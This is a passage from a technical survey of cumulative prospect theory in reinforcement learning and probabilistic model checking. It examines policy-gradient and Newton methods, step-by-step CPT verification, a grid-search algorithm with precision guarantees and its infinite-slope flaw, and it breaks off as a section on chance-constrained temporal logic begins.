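The estimate of φ can be infinite because the standard weighting functions have infinite slope at 0 and 1. Step 3 uses the slope of w⁺ at 0 if one of the m runs does better than all n sorted runs, and the slope at 1 if all n runs end in gains.

The steepness also affects which policies are optimal. In the coin example, the first tiny chance of winning 24 adds more to the objective than it takes away. The same would be true if the top prize were 10.01, although the optimal policy would then choose the second action very rarely. This effect comes from the formula's shape at probabilities where Tversky and Kahneman did not vouch for it.

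Lepel and Barakat deal with the problem by cutting off the ends of the curve and stretching what is left over the whole range:

w_η(p) = (w(η + (1 − 2η)p) − w(η)) / (w(1 − η) − w(η))

For any cutoff η above zero, the slopes are finite and the guarantees apply. But the cut removes much of the overweighting of rare events, which is often the reason for choosing CPT. With η = 0.01, an event of probability 1% has a weight of 3.0% instead of 5.5%, and one of probability 0.1% has a weight of 0.35% instead of 1.4%. A smaller η keeps the weights closer to the original, but lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of runs needed for the guarantee in the second batch several hundredfold. There is still no proof for the uncut curves. The experiments mostly use weighting functions made of straight segments, whose slopes are finite but jump at the corners, so the theorem does not cover them either.

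### What the trained policies did

The simplest simulation in Lepel and Barakat offers a choice between a certain reward of 2 and an even gamble between 5 and 0, then repeats the choice with the signs reversed. The researchers trained each method five times on each version. REINFORCE chose the option with the higher mean, which was the gamble for gains and the certain option for losses. A policy gradient with an exponential, risk-averse utility chose the certain option in both versions. The CPT agent chose the certain option for gains and the gamble for losses, which is the reflection effect that prospect theory describes in people.

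They conclude that expected utility cannot produce both choices, but an S-shaped utility can. With their exponent of 0.6, the certain gain is worth 2^0.6 = 1.52 and the gamble 0.5 · 5^0.6 = 1.31. For losses, both values become negative and are multiplied by the loss factor, so the gamble has the higher value. This does not require probability weighting. The main text describes an S-shaped weighting function, but the coefficients listed for this experiment appear to leave the probabilities undistorted.

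If the problem has the right structure, an agent can show the reflection effect without an S-shaped utility. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, an agent with linear rewards does so because its choices affect its future. Near the catastrophic state, it chooses the safe action when the process tends to grow, even though the risky action has the higher immediate mean. When the process tends to decline, it chooses the risky action, even though the safe action has the lower immediate expected loss. The pattern held across 495 configurations. An observer therefore can't infer a CPT objective from this behaviour alone.

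A 5 × 5 grid experiment was meant to show the effect of overweighting small probabilities. Each step gives a reward of −10, the goal gives 50,000, and two cells give −1,000. Another cell gives 1,000,000 with probability 0.01 and −1,000 otherwise. The CPT policy headed for that cell more than the exponential-utility policy did. But the cell is worth 9,010 on average, so an agent maximising the mean also has reason to go there, and the experiment didn't include one for comparison. The exponential utility is also badly scaled. It depends on exp(−0.1 · R), which a computer rounds to zero when the return R is 50,000, so large returns all get the same utility.

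A more informative test involves a house with solar panels and a battery that trades electricity over 24 hours at prices from the French market. The researchers trained policies with neutral, risk-averse and risk-seeking weighting functions and ran them 10,000 times. The weighting had the intended effect. The risk-averse policy kept its battery charged until late in the day, and its bad outcomes were the mildest of the three. The risk-seeking policy sold heavily when prices were high, at the risk of having to buy power back at night, and its good outcomes were the best of the three. The neutral policy had the highest mean.

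Local optima were an obstacle in a traffic task, where a car crosses a 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 grid of roads with a fast but congestion-prone centre. The trained risk-averse policies avoided the centre, and some of them randomised at certain junctions. To learn these policies, the researchers had to add a bonus for random exploration, and on the larger grid they first trained the policy on the mean return.

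They also trained agents to trade Bitcoin on prices from 2018 to 2022 and to balance a simulated pendulum. In the trading task, lowering either the reference point or the utility exponent raised the CPT-value. Both changes alter the scale of the score, so the higher values are not evidence of better trading. The same caveat applies to the pendulum, where an exponent of 1.4 gave much higher scores than smaller exponents.

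### Gradients against SPSA

SPSA's estimate of each parameter's slope also includes the effects of all the other parameters, with random signs. If all d parameters have the same slope, the resulting error has a standard deviation of √(d − 1) times that slope, so the number of runs needed to average it away grows in proportion to d. Lepel and Barakat's bound for the policy gradient depends directly on d only through log d.

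They tested this on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. The policy has a separate set of action probabilities for each cell, so the number of parameters grows from at most 36 to at most 324. All the cells on one diagonal end the run with the same mean reward but different risks, and the centre cell has no risk. They tuned the step sizes of both methods, then trained each method ten times per grid. SPSA did worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient continued to perform well. They show the learning curves but don't quantify the gap. The result agrees with the theory but comes from a single family of small problems.

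### Using curvature

A zero gradient can also mark a saddle point, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. A policy Newton method from 2025 avoids these points for distortion riskmetrics, which generalize distortion risk measures by allowing weighting functions that need not increase or end at 1. Distortion riskmetrics include measures of spread such as the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs.

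The method estimates both the gradient and the curvature of the objective from sampled runs. Each update maximizes a quadratic approximation of the objective with a cubic penalty on long steps. In the published analysis, the method takes on the order of 1/ε^3.5 runs to reach a point that is approximately flat and not a clear saddle (Lepel and Barakat quote 1/ε³). The analysis assumes that the weighting function has three bounded derivatives, which excludes CVaR and the uncut CPT curves. No comparable guarantee exists for CPT objectives.

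In one experiment, an agent crosses a 4 × 12 grid along a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 per fall. When the Newton method was used to maximise the Gini deviation, the agent's mean return was −13.6 and its worst was −123. When the same method was used to maximise the mean, the figures were −16.0 and −24. The first agent walks close to the edge, as expected from an objective that rewards spread. The second agent's training must have stalled, because an agent that had maximised the mean could not have a lower mean than the first. Using curvature improved the result only slightly. A first-order method with the same Gini objective averaged −14.1, and the returns of both methods had standard deviations of about 5. The Newton method learned faster at first on a simulated humanoid, but there was no clear difference on a pole-balancing task.

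### Several agents and unknown preferences

Two papers apply CPT to settings with several learners. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), agents in repeated games estimate payoffs by Q-learning and then choose the action with the highest prospect-theoretic value. *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) studies players who must learn which partner suits them best. It uses only part of CPT, because it weights the probabilities of gains and losses with the same function and omits the curved utility.

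Lepel and Barakat assume the designer already knows the utility and weighting functions, for example from surveys or earlier behavioural studies. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) instead considers a robot that must infer what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviours with uncertain results. The usual methods model people as maximising expected utility, so the way someone weights probabilities can distort the inferred utilities. For example, a person who overweights a 1% chance of a collision will seem to dislike collisions more than they do. The study uses simulated users, including one with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, to compare learners based on expected utility with learners based on CPT.

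## Applying prospect theory at every step: the 2018 verification method

The bettor with two coupons did best by choosing the second bet according to how the first had turned out. This dependence on the past makes the whole-run CPT-value hard to optimise, and one way to remove it is to change the objective. Lin and Marcus apply CPT to one transition at a time in *Dynamic programming with non-convex risk-sensitive measures* (2013). With Jie, they extended the idea to infinite horizons in *Probabilistically distorted risk-sensitive infinite-horizon dynamic programming* (2018). Cubuktepe and Topcu turned the step-by-step objective into a model-checking method in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (2018).

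### One lottery per state

Start at the last step and work backwards. In each state s, the agent faces a lottery over the next reward plus the value of the state it lands in, and it picks the action probabilities δ that give this lottery the highest CPT-value:

V_t(s) = max over δ of CPT( r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′) )

This is a Bellman equation with CPT in place of the mean. It works because CPT is monotone, meaning that improving an outcome never lowers the CPT-value. Improving a plan from tomorrow onwards, in every state, therefore never makes it worse today, so the agent can settle tomorrow's choices before today's. For the bettor, the second coupon becomes the same problem whether the first won 50 euros or lost 5.

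Ruszczyński had already built dynamic programming of this kind for coherent risk measures, a class that includes CVaR. Coherent measures must be convex, and CPT is not. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* credits Lin and Marcus with extending the approach to nonconvex criteria. Lin's thesis, *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, keeps only two of the usual conditions, monotonicity and the rule that doubling all rewards doubles the value. The second rules out Tversky and Kahneman's curved value function, so the thesis applies its theorem to CPT with linear utility. Brihaye and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs in this line of work need further restrictions, such as bounded rewards or runs that are certain to end.

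The thesis illustrates the objective with a deliberately crude model of careers. A poor person with one decision left can take a job, for a total reward of 3, or start a company, which gives 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 1. The company's mean is 1.1. The weighting function is

w(p) = exp(−0.5 · (−ln p)^0.9)

which turns 0.001 into 0.058 and gives the company a CPT-value of 6.74. The best policy is to start the company with probability 0.85 and take the job otherwise, for a CPT-value of 7.12. In the version with an infinite horizon, an agent that maximises the mean never starts a company, while the CPT agent does so about 87% of the time unless it is already rich.

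The method treats the coin toss and the transition as a single lottery, so randomising can still help, as it did for the whole-run objective. Dynamic programming makes the plan consistent from one step to the next, but the agent still has to commit to the result of each toss.

### Sorting the successors

In model checking, the reward is usually whether a run satisfies the requirement. For many temporal-logic formulas, this means checking whether the run reaches a set of target states, if necessary in a larger model that also tracks progress through the formula. Each state then has a value between 0 and 1, which for an ordinary query is the highest probability of reaching the target from that state.

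Cubuktepe and Topcu explain their method on a model with four states. In state 1, action a leads to state 3 for certain, and action b leads to state 4 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. States 2, 3 and 4 have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If q is the probability of choosing b, we can write the mean value by climbing through the successors in order:

0.2 + (0.5 − 0.2) · (1 − 0.6q) + (0.9 − 0.5) · 0.4q

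Under every policy, the agent reaches a state worth at least 0.2. It reaches a state worth at least 0.5 with probability 1 − 0.6q, and state 4, which is worth 0.9, with probability 0.4q. Its probability of success is therefore 0.2 + 0.3(1 − 0.6q) + 0.4(0.4q) = 0.5 − 0.02q. This is highest when q = 0, so an agent that maximises the probability of success always picks a.

Written this way, the formula contains the cumulative probabilities that CPT needs. With u for the utility function, the CPT version is

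u(0.2) + (u(0.5) − u(0.2)) · w(1 − 0.6q) + (u(0.9) − u(0.5)) · w(0.4q)

The paper's example ends with this formula. With the weighting function above and u(x) = x^0.88, which the paper uses in most of its experiments, choosing a scores 0.543 and choosing b scores 0.664. The highest-scoring policy chooses b about 80% of the time and scores 0.666. Its true probability of success is 0.484, lower than the 0.5 from always choosing a.

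### A difference of convex functions

For a state with many actions and successors, finding the best δ means maximising a sum of weighted terms with no convenient shape. Cubuktepe and Topcu first replace w with something easier to handle. An ordinary polynomial won't do, because w has infinite slope at zero, and a fit with a polynomial of degree 25 goes badly wrong. They use a sum of powers that may be fractional:

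w(p) ≈ 0.00231p^0.05 + 0.00128p^0.1 + 0.19578p^0.35 + 0.59897p^0.4 + 0.15968p^0.95 + 0.03318p^3 + 0.00847p^23

At p = 0.5 the fit gives 0.6978, compared with the exact value of 0.6980. It is off by more than a tenth only when p is below about one in a million.

Powers with exponents below 1 are concave and the other two are convex. The cumulative probabilities are linear in δ, so the whole objective is also a concave part plus a convex part, or equivalently a difference of two convex functions. The convex-concave procedure exploits this. To maximise the objective, it

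1. starts from any policy,
2. replaces the convex part by its tangent at that policy, which leaves a concave problem that standard software solves reliably,
3. takes the solution as the new policy and repeats until the improvement is negligible.

The tangent never lies above the convex part, so the simplified objective is never greater than the true one, and each round's solution is at least as good as the last. To minimise a cost, the procedure linearises the concave part instead.

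The procedure ends at a local optimum, which is a much greater risk when the agent minimises than when it maximises. The thesis shows that a strictly concave weighting function leaves only one best δ when maximising, and this w is concave up to about p = 0.81, so bad local optima should be uncommon in that case. Minimising a nearly concave function is different. If the target in the four-state example is something to avoid, the lowest score is 0.543, from always choosing a. But if the procedure starts from a policy that picks b more than about 80% of the time, it moves towards b and stops at 0.664. In so small a problem one could compare the actions directly, but the same thing can happen at any of thousands of states in a larger one, and backward recursion carries each error to earlier steps.

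Cubuktepe and Topcu do not bound how far their result can be from the best CPT-value, and they list such bounds as future work. Algorithms with guaranteed precision came later, for the whole-run objective.

### The grid

In the first experiment, a robot crosses a grid of 50 by 50 cells, 300 of which hold obstacles. Each move costs 1, hitting an obstacle costs 50, and the horizon is 100 steps. The paper puts the probability of moving as intended at only 0.2, with a random neighbouring cell otherwise, though 0.2 may be meant as the chance of slipping. Cubuktepe and Topcu ran each policy 500 times:

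| Policy | Crashes in 500 runs | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 41 | 38.1 |
| CPT | 6 | 57.6 |

The drop from 8.2% to 1.2% is far too large to be chance, but the routes were about 50% longer. A designer could also have sought this trade-off by raising the penalty. If a crashed run has the same cost under both policies, a risk-neutral agent, which minimises mean cost, would prefer the CPT policy's results once that cost exceeds about 313. The experiment didn't test a risk-neutral agent with a higher penalty, so it doesn't show that CPT finds safer routes than such an agent would.

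The paper describes its weighting function as the inverted S of prospect theory, which raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. It does bend that way, but it exceeds p for every p between zero and about 0.999:

| Probability | Weight in the experiment | Standard weight for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.139 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.261 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.454 |
| 0.9 | 0.936 | 0.775 |
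| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.945 |

The formula belongs to a family that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. The factor of 0.5 makes the curve cross the diagonal at almost 1, instead of at about 0.37 as it would with a factor of 1.

In the grid example, outcomes are costs, and w is applied to the probability that the cost reaches at least a given level. This gives nearly every bad event, rare or common, more weight than its probability, so the agent is pessimistic in general rather than especially attentive to rare disasters. In the career example, outcomes are rewards, so the same function gives nearly every good event more weight and makes the agent reckless. Whether this curve produces a cautious agent therefore depends on whether the designer expresses outcomes as costs or as rewards.

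The utility function probably contributed to the long routes as well. The method applies the exponent 0.88 at every step, to the cost of the step plus the already shrunken value of what follows. For a certain cost of 1 per move this means

V_t = (1 + V_{t+1})^0.88

which levels off at 4.4 after a couple of dozen moves. Certain routes of 38 and 58 moves have the same value to three decimal places, while a cost of 50 on the next move still counts for 31. An agent that gets extra distance almost free has little reason to squeeze past an obstacle. The experiment does not separate this effect from the weighting, and neither resembles the loss aversion that drove the bettor's choice, since all the outcomes are on the same side of the reference point.

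### Shared coins and surge prices

The second experiment uses a standard test case for model checkers, a protocol by which computers agree on one of two values with the help of a shared random walk. A parameter K sets how far the walk must go before a process decides, so a larger K makes disagreement rarer. One query asks for the maximum probability that the protocol finishes with the processes in disagreement:

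| K | States | Maximum probability | CPT score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 | 0.108 | 0.315 | 42 |
| 16 | 2,064 | 0.016 | 0.212 | 472 |

Raising K from 2 to 16 removes 85% of the risk, but the CPT score falls by only a third, so an engineer who looked only at the score would greatly underestimate the improvement. Another query concerns the minimum probability that all the coins end up with the value 1. The true probabilities for K = 2, 16 and 64 are 0.383, 0.484 and 0.498, yet one of the CPT scores is 0.722. Cubuktepe and Topcu acknowledge that their measure "tends to inflate the probability" of satisfying both properties, and they attribute this to the weighting and utility functions together. With K = 64 the model has 8,208 states, and the two queries took 33 and 49 minutes on an ordinary laptop processor.

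The third experiment models a passenger who has five chances to accept a ride or wait for the price to change. The price multiplier is 1, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2, and the fares come from Uber's rates in Washington, DC. At the first chance, the computed policy accepts with probability 0.88 at the normal price, 0.25 at 1.4 and 0.13 at 2.2. By the fifth, it accepts with probability at least 0.98 at any price.

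The paper calls this passenger "relatively risk-averse", but the transition probabilities alone would produce much the same pattern. The multiplier averages 1.06 after a wait at the normal price, so waiting is pointless there, but a wait at 2.2 brings it down to 1.86 on average, which makes waiting sensible for anyone who isn't in a hurry. The benefit of a ride also shrinks with time, which is a reason to stop waiting. The weighting mainly adds randomness, since a passenger who maximised the mean would never need to choose at random. The experiment includes neither a mean-maximising passenger for comparison nor data on real passengers.

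That last gap matters more here than on the grid, because the objective is meant to model human behaviour. *Probabilistically distorted risk-sensitive infinite-horizon dynamic programming* recommends CPT for modelling "what is actually done" rather than what should be done. But the step-by-step version assumes that people distort the odds again at every transition, which Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with single gambles did not test.

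### Ten steps at 99%

Suppose a robot has to get through ten steps in a row and each succeeds with probability 0.99. It completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. With linear utility, and a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the CPT-value depends on where the weighting comes in:

| Weighting function | Applied once, w(0.99¹⁰) | Applied at every step, w(0.99)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 0.904 |
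| Standard, for gains | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Cubuktepe and Topcu's | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The standard function lowers 0.99 only to 0.912, but the reduction compounds over ten steps. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides up the task. If the same robot's task is modelled as a hundred steps that each succeed with probability 0.999, the true probability is still 0.905 and the value for the whole run is still about 0.72, but the step-by-step value drops to 0.09.

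The two columns always agree only if w is a power of p, because only then does the weight of a product equal the product of the weights. The thesis contains an example, w(p) = √p, in a model of survival after an organ transplant with illustrative figures. The patient lives another 610 months on average. Replacing each month's survival probability with its square root roughly halves the monthly risk of death and raises the value to 702 months.

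Applying the utility function at every step also distorts the scores. Under Cubuktepe and Topcu's recursion, a state that leads with certainty to a state with a score of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5^0.88 = 0.543. Ten such moves in a row raise the score to 0.82, although they don't change the chance of success. Lin's version avoids this because its utility is linear.

The output therefore cannot guarantee safety as an ordinary model-checking result can. If each of the ten steps succeeds with probability 0.987, the true probability of completing the task is 0.877. With Cubuktepe and Topcu's weighting function and linear utility, the score is 0.904, so a system that falls short of a required probability of at least 0.9 would pass. With the standard weighting function for gains, the score would be too low, and some systems that meet the requirement would fail.

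The policy this method selects is questionable, as is the value it computes. When a run can only satisfy or violate the requirement, the whole-run CPT-value is w(P(satisfied)) times a constant. Because w is increasing, the policy with the highest CPT-value is the one most likely to satisfy the requirement, so prospect theory doesn't change which policy is best. An agent that applies prospect theory at every step can choose differently only by accepting a lower probability of satisfying the requirement, as in the four-state example, where it chose a probability of 0.484 over 0.5.

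A policy's true probability of success is easy to compute. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has no choices left, and an ordinary reachability query on that chain gives the probability. Anyone who uses the step-by-step method to find a policy can run this query afterwards and state the guarantee in terms of its result.

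## Computing prospect-theoretic value with guaranteed precision

None of the methods described so far for choosing a policy under CPT guarantees how close its result is to the best CPT-value. Brihaye and colleagues presented a method that does, for an agent with a complete model of its surroundings, at the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science in 2025, along with the first results on how hard it is to compute the whole-run CPT-value of an MDP. The user chooses a precision ε, and the algorithm finds the best CPT-value to within ε. It doesn't compute the exact value, which is usually irrational, and CPT's parameters are only estimates of human behaviour anyway.

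### From a policy to a lottery

The method covers problems in which the only reward in a run comes at the end. Some states are targets, each with a fixed reward, and the outcome of a run is the reward of the first target it reaches, or 0 if it never reaches one. The robot at the junction fits this form because its wheel-spins carry no penalty, so every run ends with a reward of 7, 9 or −100.

For a fixed policy, a reachability query gives the probability of each outcome. CPT is then applied once, to the resulting lottery (the list of outcomes with their probabilities). Brihaye and colleagues prove that this gives the same CPT-value as the usual definition. The problem therefore splits into two parts. The first is to find which lotteries policies can produce, which doesn't involve prospect theory. The second is to find which of those lotteries has the highest CPT-value.

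For the robot, one equation answers the first question. Let C be the expected number of times it chooses the corridor and L the expected number of times it tries the ledge. It makes one choice at the start and another after every wheel-spin, so

C + L = 1 + 0.5 · L

The outcome 7 has probability C, the outcome 9 has probability 0.495 · L, and a fall has probability 0.005 · L. The solutions form a line segment from "always take the corridor" (C = 1, L = 0) to "always try the ledge" (C = 0, L = 2). The policy "try the ledge once, and take the corridor if the wheels spin" is the midpoint, with C = 0.5 and L = 1. A policy without memory can produce the same lottery by choosing the corridor with probability 1/3 at each visit to the junction, because 0.5 of the expected 1.5 choices are for the corridor.

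*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska et al., 2008) proves that this works for any number of states and targets. Linear equations of this kind, one per state, describe every combination of target probabilities that some policy can achieve. The ratios of the expected counts give a memoryless randomised policy for each combination. The possible lotteries therefore form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that uses neither memory nor randomness.

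It follows that memoryless randomised policies are enough to reach the best CPT-value. The earlier result that the agent has to remember its accumulated reward does not apply here, because the agent receives no reward before the end. In the two-coupon problem, the model has a separate state for each result of the first bet, so a memoryless policy can still react to it.

Maximizing CPT-value sometimes requires choosing between actions at random. Brihaye and colleagues give an example in which the agent reaches a choice with probability 5/6 and otherwise gets nothing. The safe action gives a reward of 2, and the risky one gives 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. With the standard parameters, each action alone has a CPT-value of about 1.17, while taking the risky one about a third of the time raises it to 1.25.

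### Three actions

Brihaye and colleagues illustrate the achievable combinations of target probabilities with an MDP that has three actions and two target states. Action a leads to each target with probability 0.5. Action b leads to the first target with probability 0.8 and otherwise to neither, and action c does the same for the second target. The actions therefore achieve the probability pairs (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), and randomised policies achieve all weighted averages of these pairs. For example, a fair coin toss between a and c gives (0.25, 0.65). (The paper attributes this point to a and b, which actually give (0.65, 0.25).) The Pareto frontier, where neither probability can rise without the other falling, consists of the line segments from (0.8, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and from there to (0, 0.8).

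The example has no rewards. Suppose that the first target pays 10, the second pays 30, and missing both pays nothing. With the standard parameters:

| Policy | P(0) | P(10) | P(30) | Mean | CPT-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 12.79 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 4.61 |
| c | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 24 | 12.12 |
| Fair coin between a and c | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 22 | 11.61 |

An agent that maximises the mean picks c, while a CPT agent picks a, which never leaves it with nothing. The coin toss scores lower than either action. Introducing a 10% chance of getting nothing cuts the weight of winning at least 10 from 1 to 0.71, but a further 10% only cuts it to 0.61. The coin toss therefore loses most of the weight that c loses, but gains only about half of c's benefit. A search that starts at c and accepts only improvements will stay there, even though a is better.

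In the coin example of the policy-gradient section, by contrast, the mixture scored higher than both actions. The CPT-value can therefore have both peaks and valleys between two corners of the polytope, which rules out the standard fast methods of optimisation. Brihaye and colleagues also try to prove that the CPT-value is not pseudo-convex, since pseudo-convexity would make it easier to optimise. Their counterexample fails because the slope they give as 0.245 is actually −0.245, and with the correct sign the example is consistent with pseudo-convexity. Their conclusion is still correct, because a pseudo-convex function is never higher at a mixture than at both of the points mixed, as the CPT-value is in the coin example.

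### The algorithm

For an MDP with k possible outcomes, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Collapse every part of the model in which the agent could stay forever.
2. Set up a query with one target set for each outcome, including 0.
3. Approximate the Pareto frontier of this query.
4. Search the frontier on a grid for the point with the highest CPT-value.

The first step handles runs that never end. Suppose an agent can either wait in a state forever, which gives 0, or move to a target with reward −5. Waiting is better, but the query would not count this option because a run that waits forever reaches no target. The algorithm therefore replaces each region where the agent can wait forever with a single state. This state keeps all the region's exits and adds an action, "stay", that leads to a new final state worth 0. Every run then ends with probability 1, and the best CPT-value is the same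 as before.

The second step has to include the outcome 0 because a higher probability of any target counts as an improvement on a Pareto frontier, even if the target is a bad outcome such as the bottom of the stairs. In the three-action example, a coin toss between b and c gives (0.4, 0.4), which the frontier omits because a gives (0.5, 0.5). Adding the probability of missing both targets as a third coordinate changes the points to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), and neither dominates the other. Since the probabilities in a lottery always add up to 1, no lottery can dominate another, and the frontier contains every lottery that some policy can produce.

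An exact frontier can be too large to write down. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states and only two targets in which the number of corners grows at least as fast as n to a multiple of log n, which is faster than any polynomial. They instead compute a shorter list of achievable points such that every achievable point is at most 1 + ε times some point on the list, in every coordinate. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) gives a more practical method, which repeatedly maximises weighted sums of the objectives by value iteration, the repeated substitution that model checkers use for single queries. Each round adds a point to the approximation. On the paper's benchmarks, the method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and could handle models more than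 ten times as large.

The fourth step divides the space of probability vectors into small cubes. For each cube that contains part of the frontier, the algorithm computes the CPT-value of one point in it, and it returns the highest value found. This is brute force, but it can't get stuck at a local optimum. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the cubes must be so small that the CPT-value changes by no more than ε within any of them. Brihaye and colleagues bound how fast it can change by the constant

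K = u* · s · (2k² + k)

where u* is the largest subjective value of any outcome, ignoring signs, and s is the steepest slope of the weighting functions. The number of cubes is then

(K · √k / ε)^k

An error in the frontier can also change the CPT-value by up to K times the size of the error, so the third step needs a precision of about ε/K.

### What it costs

A Markov chain has only one lottery to evaluate, and the computation takes polynomial time. For MDPs, the running time is exponential in the number of outcomes, but it grows only polynomially with the size of the model if the precision, the number of outcomes and the largest subjective value are fixed. Brihaye and colleagues consider this the typical case, since a model may have millions of states but only a few outcomes.

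The grid is enormous even for tiny problems. A single coupon has four possible outcomes (−5, 0, 20 and 50). For an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.6 · 10¹⁷ cubes even with undistorted probabilities, although the possible lotteries form only a line segment between the two bets. Two coupons have ten outcomes and require more than 10⁵⁵ cubes. In practice, the paper recommends a branch-and-bound search, which starts with large regions and subdivides only those that might still contain the best point. This can greatly reduce computation, but the worst case remains exponential. The paper does not prove that the problem is inherently hard, so a faster algorithm may exist.

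### Long-run averages and running totals

The method extends to the long-run average reward for systems that operate indefinitely. Every run eventually settles in some part of the model that it never leaves, and its average depends only on what happens there. The algorithm computes the best average the agent can achieve in each such part and uses it as the reward for choosing "stay". It can ignore lower averages in the same part because replacing an outcome with a better one never lowers the CPT-value.

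This conversion takes polynomial time, and according to Brihaye and colleagues, all their results carry over. But each part of the model can have a different long-run average, so the number of outcomes k, which is the exponent in the running time, can grow with the size of the model. The argument that k is usually small is therefore weaker for long-run averages than for rewards that a designer assigns to a few final states.

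The method does not handle rewards or penalties that accumulate on the way to a target. If the robot lost a point for each wheel-spin, it could reach the desk with a return of 9, 8, 7 and so on without limit. No set of states would correspond to a return of 7, and the query would need infinitely many targets. Appendix D of the paper gives a simpler case, a single state that the run leaves with probability 0.5 at each step, collecting 1 point per step. The total is n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the CPT-value is an infinite sum. This sum is easy to approximate for one chain (about 2.07 with the standard parameters, compared with a mean of 2), but an MDP has a different sum for every policy.

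A designer could make the set of outcomes finite by storing the running total in the state, up to some cap. With whole-number costs and a cap of 100, there are about a hundred outcomes, which makes the search infeasible because its running time grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

### The infinite slope

The constant K is finite only if the weighting functions are Lipschitz, meaning that their slope is bounded. In Appendix C, Brihaye and colleagues argue that the functions are Lipschitz because they are increasing and stay between 0 and 1, but these properties are not enough. For example, the square root has both on this interval, and its slope at 0 is infinite. The standard weighting functions, which the paper uses in its examples, have infinite slope at both 0 and 1. For them K is infinite, no cube is small enough, and the proof of the error bound fails. The result for Markov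 chains is unaffected, because linear equations give the probabilities exactly.

The paper does not fix this problem, but other results can be combined to do so. Prashanth and colleagues had worked with the weaker Hölder condition, under which a change of δ in the probability changes the weight by at most H · δ^α. In *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, Fang, Chen and Liu (2026) prove that the standard weighting functions satisfy this condition with α = c and H = 2/c, where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Just below p = 1, the weight falls short of 1 by about (1 − p)^c / c, so H must be at least 1/c, and their value is at most twice the smallest possible one.

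They also derive a bound for the CPT-value itself. If the cumulative probabilities of two lotteries differ by at most δ, their CPT-values differ by at most

(H⁺ · M⁺ + H⁻ · M⁻) · δ^0.61

where M⁺ is the subjective value of the largest gain and M⁻ that of the largest loss, without its sign. An earlier lemma, in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019), also allows Hölder weighting functions, but it requires the slope of the utility function to be bounded, which rules out the standard exponent of 0.88.

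With this bound, a finer grid repairs the algorithm. An error of ε now requires a spacing proportional to ε^(1/0.61), or about ε^1.64, rather than the ε in the original proof. Halving the error multiplies the number of cubes by about 2^(1.64k) instead of 2^k. The third step needs a similarly finer approximation of the frontier, which still takes polynomial time. The running time stays polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the number of outcomes, so the complexity result for MDPs still holds, with a larger exponent.

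An evenly spaced grid is wasteful, though, because the curves are steep only near their ends. It is better to space the grid lines so that the weight, instead of the probability, rises by the same amount from each line to the next. The CPT-value is a sum of terms that each depend on a single cumulative probability through a single weighting function, so if each weight rises in N equal steps, two lotteries in the same cell differ in CPT-value by at most (M⁺ + M⁻)/N, however steep the curves are. For each cell, a linear program built from the equations of Etessami and colleagues can determine whether any policy produces a lottery there. This method needs neither the approximate frontier nor a bound on the slope.

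For one coupon and an error of 0.1, the grids compare as follows:

| Grid | Weighting functions | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Brihaye and colleagues | None | 2.6 · 10¹⁷ |
| Brihaye and colleagues | Standard | No finite number |
| Even steps in probability, with the Hölder bound | Standard | 2 · 10¹⁵ |
| Even steps in weight | Standard | 6.7 · 10⁷ |

The third grid is smaller than the first, despite the distortion, because it divides three cumulative probabilities instead of four separate ones and its error bound does not grow with the number of outcomes. In the last grid, the segment between the two bets passes through at most about 1,200 of the 67 million cells, so a search that skips empty regions would finish quickly. Better spacing removes the problem of the infinite slope, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. With two coupons, the last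 grid has about 7 · 10²⁵ cells.

Brihaye and colleagues leave to future work implementing the method and comparing the policies obtained under CPT with those obtained under other risk measures such as CVaR. As of December 2026, no implementation or follow-up seems to have appeared, so it is unknown how large a problem the method can solve in practice.

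## Chance-constrained temporal logic for vehicles with noisy perception

The verification methods in the last two sections use a model that fixes the position of every obstacle, but a vehicle that relies on cameras and laser scanners can only estimate where the walls are. If the errors are Gaussian, they can be arbitrarily large, so no position is certain to be clear of a wall, and a strict requirement such as "never touch the wall" has no solution. Engineers often respond by ignoring whatever the perception software considers unlikely and guarding against everything else as if it could happen at any moment. Jha, Raman and colleagues argue in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (2018) that this makes vehicles too cautious and makes it hard to prove anything about the system as a whole.

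Jha and Raman introduced chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL) in a 2016 conference paper. It extends signal temporal logic (STL) by allowing chance constraints as basic statements. For example, a formula can require a vehicle to be clear of a wall with at least 99% probability. Planning software then searches for controls that satisfy the formula and minimize an objective function.

### Where the probabilities go

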